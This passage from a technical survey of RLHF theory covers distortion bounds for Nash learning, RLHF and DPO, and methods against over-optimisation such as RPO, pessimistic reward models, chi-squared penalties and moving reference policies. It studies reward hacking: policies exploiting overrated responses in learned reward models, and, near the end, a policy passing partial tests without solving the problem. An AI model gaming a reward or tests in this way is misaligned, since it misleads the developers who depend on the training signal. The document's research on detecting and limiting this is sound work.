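Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much this missing information can reduce average utility. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best available policy's average utility to that of the policy the method selects, given unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 2 means the method always achieves at least half of the best available average utility. They assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that a person chooses response y over z with probability σ(s · (u(y) − u(z))). The scale s, which they write as β, measures how consistently people choose and is unrelated to the KL coefficient.

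If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D(s) = (s/2) · (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s)).

For s = 4.6, at which people choose their least preferred response over their favourite in 1 per cent of comparisons, D(s) is 2.34. To see why, suppose 2.3 per cent of users value one special response at 1 and all others at 0, while everyone else values the special response at 0 and all others at 0.01. Every comparison then splits evenly, so the special response can't be identified from the data. But its average utility is 0.023, against 0.0098 for each of the others. With many responses, guessing will rarely find it.

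Nash learning from human feedback achieves this bound. It uses no reward model, and looks for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against every policy within the same KL limit. The proof needs one inequality. For utilities between 0 and 1,

σ(s(u − v)) − 1/2 ≤ s · (u/4 − ℓv), where ℓ = (σ(s) − 1/2)/s.

Here 1/4 is the sigmoid's steepest slope and ℓ is its average slope between 0 and s. The Nash policy wins at least half of its comparisons with the best policy, so the left side, averaged over users and responses, is at least zero. The averaged right side must then be at least zero too, so the best policy's average utility is at most 1/(4ℓ) = D(s) times that of the Nash policy.

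Ordinary RLHF has weaker guarantees, and DPO has the same ones in this setting:

| Method | Distortion without a KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | D(s) | D(s) |
| RLHF and DPO | above D(s), at most D(s)² | can grow exponentially with s |

At s = 4.6, D(s)² is about 5.5. For large s, D(s) is close to s/2, while the distortion of RLHF is at least about s.

The KL limit makes RLHF worse because it can force the policy to choose between responses whose rewards are estimated badly from the data. Gölz and colleagues construct such a case with three responses, a, b and c, and s = 10. One user in a thousand values b at 1 and the other two responses at 0, while everyone else values c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0. If c appears in the data more than about 1,100 times as often as a or b, almost all the information about a and b comes from their comparisons with c. Against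 c, b wins 0.10 per cent of the time and a wins 0.06 per cent. The reward model therefore scores b above a, although a's average utility is about 100 times b's.

Without a KL limit this would do no harm, because c has both the highest reward and the highest utility. But if the reference policy almost never produces c and splits its answers between a and b, a limit of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats lets the policy move to b but not to c. Gölz and colleagues prove that a KL penalty is equivalent to such a limit, so the usual objective has the same problem.

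This example depends on how the comparisons are sampled, because the data distribution differs greatly from the reference policy. The two are often the same in practice, and Gölz and colleagues do not know how large the distortion of RLHF with a KL limit can be in that case. If developers choose the two responses in a pair together rather than drawing them independently, the distortion can be unbounded even at a fixed s. Nash learning's guarantee holds in all these cases, as long as every pair has some chance of appearing.

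All of these results concern worst cases, so they don't show how much utility RLHF loses on typical prompts. They also assume that a utility of 1 means the same for everyone. Even a policy with high average utility can serve a minority badly.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) addresses the last of these problems for systems that know something about their users. Its algorithm learns one policy that may respond differently to different groups. In the limit of many comparisons, the policy meets the bound D(s) for every group at once, even if the groups overlap. If almost all members of a group share a favourite response that the KL limit allows, the group's distortion approaches 1. The error for each group depends on the number of comparisons from that group, so a group with 1 per cent of users needs about 100 times as many comparisons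 overall as the whole population does to reach the same error.

They tested the algorithm on people's ratings of four coffees, training it on one simulated comparison per person and measuring utility with held-out ratings. The average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. Choosing among four coffees is far simpler than choosing among a language model's responses. The developer must also name the groups in advance, and if group membership is unrelated to what people prefer, no algorithm can guarantee better than D(s).

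## Which changes to the objective reduce over-optimisation?

Developers can change the reward in the standard objective, the divergence in its penalty or the reference policy. They can also stop training early or drop the penalty. None of these changes adds information about what people want, so each can only limit how far a policy exploits gaps in the data.

### Pessimism as a supervised loss

To make FREEHAND's pessimism practical, Liu and colleagues start from the objective given earlier:

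max_π min_r { η · (E_π[r] − E_μref[r] − β · KL(π, π_ref)) + L(r) }.

L(r) is the loss of r on the comparisons, and η is the weight of pessimism. They first exchange the maximum and the minimum. For a fixed r, the best policy is then the KL-regularised optimum, π_r, with a score of β log Z_r, which leaves

min_r { η · (β log Z_r − E_μref[r]) + L(r) }.

The formula for the optimum also gives r = β log π_r − β log π_ref + β log Z_r. Substituting this into E_μref[r] cancels β log Z_r and leaves −β · E_μref[log π_r] plus a constant. L(r) uses only reward differences on the same prompt, so Z_r cancels there too, and L(r) becomes the DPO loss. Developers can therefore train the policy directly by minimising

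ηβ · E_μref[−log π(y|x)] + DPO loss.

The first term is the ordinary loss for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on responses from μ_ref. Without the subtracted baseline, the objective would still contain Z_r, which nobody can compute for a language model. Liu and colleagues call the method regularised preference optimisation (RPO) and use the preferred responses in the data as μ_ref.

One example has three responses, a, b and c, and a single comparison, in which a person preferred a to b. The DPO loss is at its minimum whenever b has probability zero and a has a probability above zero, so it allows any such split of probability between a and c.

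| | a | b | c | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | |
| Reference policy | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.675 |
| One policy that minimises the DPO loss | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| RPO | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The SFT term removes c because c is not a preferred response. It also makes the policy depend on the annotator's choice being correct. If the annotator had chosen b by mistake, the policy trained with RPO would always answer b, which is worse than the reference policy.

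In 150 comparisons for each of two models of about 7 billion parameters, GPT-4 preferred RPO's responses to DPO's 56 and 54 per cent of the time. The standard error is about four points, so neither result excludes an even split. On AlpacaEval 2.0, RPO's length-adjusted win rate was 23.3 per cent against DPO's 21.2 for one model, and 15.5 against 15.4 for the other. RPO also kept the probability of the preferred responses higher during training, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign of less over-optimisation. But the SFT loss directly rewards a higher probability for these responses, so this is weak evidence about quality.

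The main theoretical objection concerns swapping the maximum and minimum. The swap is valid if the class of candidate rewards is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members, or meets a similar condition. Linear rewards meet this requirement, but the rewards that one neural network can represent generally do not. Huang and colleagues show that without convexity, a policy trained on the combined DPO and SFT losses can fail to match even a policy that the data cover well.

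### A pessimistic reward model

In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) fine-tune an ordinary reward model to make it pessimistic, then optimise a policy against it. At each fine-tuning step, their method, PET, draws 64 responses to a prompt from a base policy, picks the one with the highest score, and lowers that score relative to the reference policy's average. A second term in the loss keeps the model accurate on the human comparisons.

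Suppose people compared answers a and b but not c, and the reward model scores c highest. Lowering c's score doesn't make the model less accurate on the comparisons, so PET lowers it until it no longer exceeds a's. Reducing a's lead over b would contradict the comparisons, which limits the pessimism. But if the reference policy sometimes answers c, lowering c's score further also lowers the reference policy's average score, which raises a's score relative to that average. The scores of a and c can therefore end up equal, and a policy that maximises the reward may still answer c. The KL penalty in RPO rules out such ties between policies because it gives each reward a single optimal policy.

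Xu and colleagues nevertheless claim that PET makes the KL penalty unnecessary. They trained Pythia-1B with PPO to summarise Reddit posts, then used a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to compare its summaries with human ones.

| Reward | Win rate with KL penalty (%) | Divergence (nats) | Win rate without penalty (%) | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2 | 9.2 | 7.2 | 192.6 |
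| Pessimistic | 36.0 | 11.6 | 40.8 | 114.0 |

Without a penalty, optimising the ordinary reward caused a collapse, but optimising the pessimistic reward did not. PET could replace the penalty in this experiment, but it scored only 0.6 points higher than the ordinary reward with a penalty. The table has only one penalised result for each reward, so a weaker penalty might have worked better with the pessimistic reward than no penalty.

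Their theorem does not cover this use, because it concerns best-of-n policies. Best-of-64 diverges from its base policy by at most 3.2 nats, so PET searched for overrated responses much closer to the starting model than the policies that PPO later reached. The reward held up at 114 nats, but this was shown only by experiment, on one small model.

### A chi-squared penalty

Huang and colleagues add half the chi-squared divergence to the KL divergence and multiply the sum by β. With w = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) as before, the optimal policy then satisfies

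w + log w = (r − constant)/β,

where the constant makes the probabilities sum to 1. The extra w on the left is why large ratios grow roughly in proportion to the reward instead of exponentially.

The next table applies this formula to two earlier examples. In the first, the reference policy answers the prompt correctly 1 per cent of the time. In the second, one response in 10,000 has a flaw that the proxy overrates.

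| Penalty | β | Correct answers, first prompt (%) | Flawed responses, second prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.1 | 99.6 | 1.5 |
| KL | 0.05 | 100.0 | 69 |
| Chi-squared and KL | 0.1 | 8.7 | 0.04 |
| Chi-squared and KL | 0.05 | 17.8 | 0.09 |
| Chi-squared and KL | 0.009 | 99.9 | 0.5 |

At the same β as the KL penalty, the chi-squared penalty blocks most of the genuine improvement along with the flaw. With a β small enough to allow the improvement, it still keeps the flaw rare. Setting β too low also does less harm than under the KL penalty, because halving β roughly doubles the largest possible w instead of squaring it.

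The penalty is severe for long responses, because w compares the probabilities of whole responses. If w can't exceed 21, as with β = 0.05 and rewards between 0 and 1, the policy can raise the probability of each token in a given 100-token response by only about 3 per cent on average. The policy can favour good responses that the reference policy already gives fairly often, but it can't make a very rare response common.

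Huang and colleagues turn the objective into χPO by replacing β log w in the DPO loss with β(w + log w) and clipping the resulting reward differences. They keep the KL term because the optimum under chi-squared regularisation alone can give some responses zero probability, which the derivation does not allow. Any positive weight on the KL term gives the same guarantee.

With a suitable β, χPO's shortfall from a target policy is at most proportional to √(C/n), where n is the number of comparisons and C is 1 plus the target's chi-squared divergence from π_ref. χPO can therefore match a well-covered policy even if the data cover other policies badly, whereas the corresponding guarantee for DPO requires the data to cover every candidate policy. χPO also doesn't need the convexity condition.

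The theorem assumes that π_ref generated the compared responses, that people's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the policy class contains the optimum and that the implied rewards are bounded. Its bound includes a factor of e^(2R), where R is the maximum reward. This factor is about 22,000 for R = 5, so the theorem is more useful for comparing methods than for choosing a dataset size. The best β depends on C, which developers do not know in advance. A β chosen without knowing C gives a weaker guarantee, proportional to C/√n.

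### When the proxy only correlates with the true reward

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) derives a chi-squared penalty without assuming that the reward was learned from comparisons. It requires only that the proxy and true rewards have a positive correlation, ρ, under a base policy. It defines reward hacking as when optimising the proxy gives a lower true reward than the base policy does.

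A short calculation gives their guarantee. Centre both rewards on the base policy and divide each by its standard deviation. The standardised proxy P can then be written as

P = ρT + √(1 − ρ²) · E,

where T is the standardised true reward and E is an error with variance 1 that is uncorrelated with T. By the earlier chi-squared bound, the average of E under a policy is at most √χ². Rearranging gives

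E_π[T] ≥ ( E_π[P] − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²) ) / ρ.

Suppose ρ = 0.8 and χ² = 4. If the proxy rises by 2 standard deviations, the true reward must rise by at least (2 − 1.2)/0.8 = 1. If the proxy rises by only 1, the lower bound is −0.25, so the true reward could fall. The base policy has a bound of zero, so a policy that maximises the bound cannot do worse than the base policy, though Laidlaw and colleagues do not guarantee that it will do better.

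In the resulting objective, the coefficient on √χ² is the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − ρ²). *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) notes that this keeps the policy closer to the base policy when the correlation is weak. Developers rarely know ρ, since measuring it requires the true reward. The correlation is also computed over prompts and responses together, so adding a different arbitrary constant to the rewards for each prompt can change ρ without changing which response is better.

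For a chatbot that gives one response to each prompt, the penalty compares the two policies' distributions over responses. For tasks with many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues apply it to the occupancy measure, the distribution of situations and actions that a policy encounters over time. One of their tests simulated insulin treatment with a proxy that overweighted the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step takes actions close to the base policy's, but the patient's glucose gradually leaves the healthy range. A chi-squared penalty on actions did no better than the base policy, while the same penalty on occupancy closed most of the gap between the base policy and a policy trained on the true reward. The occupancy penalty requires training an extra network to estimate how much more often one policy reaches each situation than the other.

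In the language-model test, a larger reward model supplied the true reward. The base policy scored 16.37, training without a penalty gave 9.16, the best KL penalty gave 16.81, and the best chi-squared penalty gave 16.94. The difference between the two penalties is smaller than the KL result's standard deviation of 0.27 across five runs. Chi-squared results varied less between runs and remained good over a wider range of coefficients.

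### The methods side by side

Xu and colleagues compared several of these methods on the same data with the same small starting model. The tasks were to summarise text and to continue film reviews with positive sentiment. In the review task, the language model that scored sentiment also labelled the training comparisons, so the test score was the true reward.

| Method | Summaries: wins against human ones (%) | Reviews: positive sentiment (%) |
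|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 25.6 | 89.6 |
| PPO with KL penalty | 40.2 | 91.8 |
| DPO | 38.8 | 95.0 |
| RPO | 34.0 | 93.5 |
| χPO | 39.2 | 92.8 |
| PET, then PPO without penalty | 40.8 | 98.3 |

RPO did worse than DPO on both tasks, contrary to Liu and colleagues' results. χPO did about as well as DPO on summaries and worse on reviews. PET's lead on reviews is clearer, although the score measures only sentiment, not other aspects of quality. Xu and colleagues used their own implementation of χPO with the original paper's settings, so tuning each method might change the ranking. The results are final scores, which do not show how quickly each method deteriorates under further optimisation.

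### Moving the reference policy

Lambert notes that developers sometimes use an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning as the reference policy instead of the model they started with. Repeatedly resetting the reference while keeping the reward fixed weakens the penalty. The first optimum is proportional to π_ref · e^(r/β). Using it as the new reference and training to the optimum again gives π_ref · e^(2r/β), the same result as a single run with β/2. In the example with the flaw, a second round at β = 0.1 raises the share of flawed responses from 1.5 to 69 per cent. A reset is safer if the developer first corrects the reward model with comparisons of the new policy's responses.

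He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, move the reference continuously. PPO penalises divergence from the initial model, π_0, and separately limits how far each update can move from the current policy, π_t. He and colleagues argue that, as the two models drift apart, few policies remain close to both. They replace the two restrictions with one penalty:

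β · [α · KL(π, π_0) + (1 − α) · KL(π, π_t)].

By the earlier result for several reference policies, this equals a single KL penalty towards the geometric mean of π_0 and π_t, up to a constant. If each update reaches its optimum exactly, then

π_{t+1} ∝ π_0^α · π_t^(1−α) · e^(r/β).

Repeating the update leads to a policy proportional to π_0 · e^(r/(αβ)), the ordinary KL-regularised optimum with coefficient αβ. With β = 0.05 and α = 0.1, that coefficient is 0.005. In theory, the method approaches a weakly penalised optimum in small steps and offers no better trade-off between reward and divergence from π_0. Any advantage over PPO must therefore come from the path training takes towards the optimum.

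DAR samples responses from the current policy and fine-tunes the policy on them with different weights. A response's weight rises with its reward and falls if the current policy makes it more likely than π_0 does. With Qwen2-7B as the policy and a larger Qwen model supplying the rewards, DAR beat the starting model in 92.4 per cent of comparisons on average over three tasks, against 85.2 for GRPO and 78.8 for PPO. With Qwen2.5-7B as the policy and GPT-5.1 as the judge, the figures were 82.6, 75.2 and 65.0. The lead was smaller when a reward model trained on human preferences supplied the reward, with DAR beating the starting model in 54.2 per cent of AlpacaEval comparisons and GRPO in 50.5.

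When He and colleagues optimised the merged objective with a standard policy-gradient method instead of weighted fine-tuning, the reward collapsed during training, which fits the view that the training procedure matters. They also report that DAR achieves more reward for a given divergence than other methods, but they measure DAR's divergence from the moving reference, which makes it look smaller than if they had measured it from π_0.

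Setting α to zero, which removes the pull towards π_0, made responses needlessly long, and 8 per cent never ended properly. The formula predicts this kind of failure, because the coefficient αβ is then zero and nothing limits the total movement.

### Stopping early

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty acted much like early stopping, so a developer could stop early instead. Choosing when to stop requires some measure of true quality, and one stopping point has to serve every prompt. If training passed through the exact KL-regularised optima, going from β = 0.1 to β = 0.05 would raise the success rate from 2 to 99.8 per cent on a problem that the reference policy solves once in a million attempts. The same change would also make the flaw in the earlier example appear in most responses to its prompt. Using a single β for all prompts has the same difficulty.

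### Training without a penalty

Matrenok and colleagues write that some developers who train with verifiable rewards omit the KL penalty so that the policy can move further, while other researchers report that a carefully designed penalty improves both reasoning and stability. Even without a penalty, the policy may stay fairly close to its starting point. Lambert describes a 2026 finding by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal that, among the policies that solve a new task, reinforcement learning tends to find one with a small KL divergence from the original model. In their experiments, this divergence also predicted how much the model forgot about earlier tasks.

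If a program reliably checks the answers, the high-scoring policy nearest the starting model is usually a good one, because it mostly gives correct answers that the model could already produce. With a learned reward, the nearest high-scoring policy may exploit the reward model, and training may end far from the starting model, as it did with the ordinary reward in Xu and colleagues' summarisation test.

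Removing the penalty also did more harm with learned rewards than with verifiable ones. Jia and colleagues used verifiable rewards and found that removing it barely changed the average score. With learned rewards, Xu and colleagues saw the win rate collapse, and Laidlaw and colleagues saw the true reward fall well below that of the base policy. The experiments differ in model, algorithm and length of training, so the type of reward may not explain the whole difference.

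With a reliable checker, the reward also stops pushing the policy to change once every answer is correct, because all answers then have the same reward. A learned reward almost always scores some responses higher than others, so it keeps pushing. A checker that tests only some cases is itself a proxy, and a policy can learn to pass the tests without solving the problem.

One learned component is enough to make an aggregated reward vulnerable to over-optimisation. Suppose a developer gives 1 for a correct answer and adds 0.1 times a learned style score between 0 and 1. When nearly all answers are correct, almost all differences in reward come from the style score. If one correct answer scores 0.5 higher on style than another, the optimal policy with a KL coefficient of β = 0.01 multiplies the reference policy's probability ratio between them by e^(0.1 × 0.5 / 0.01) = e^5 ≈ 148. Without the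 KL penalty, the optimal policy produces only correct answers with the highest style score, including any that the style model overrates.
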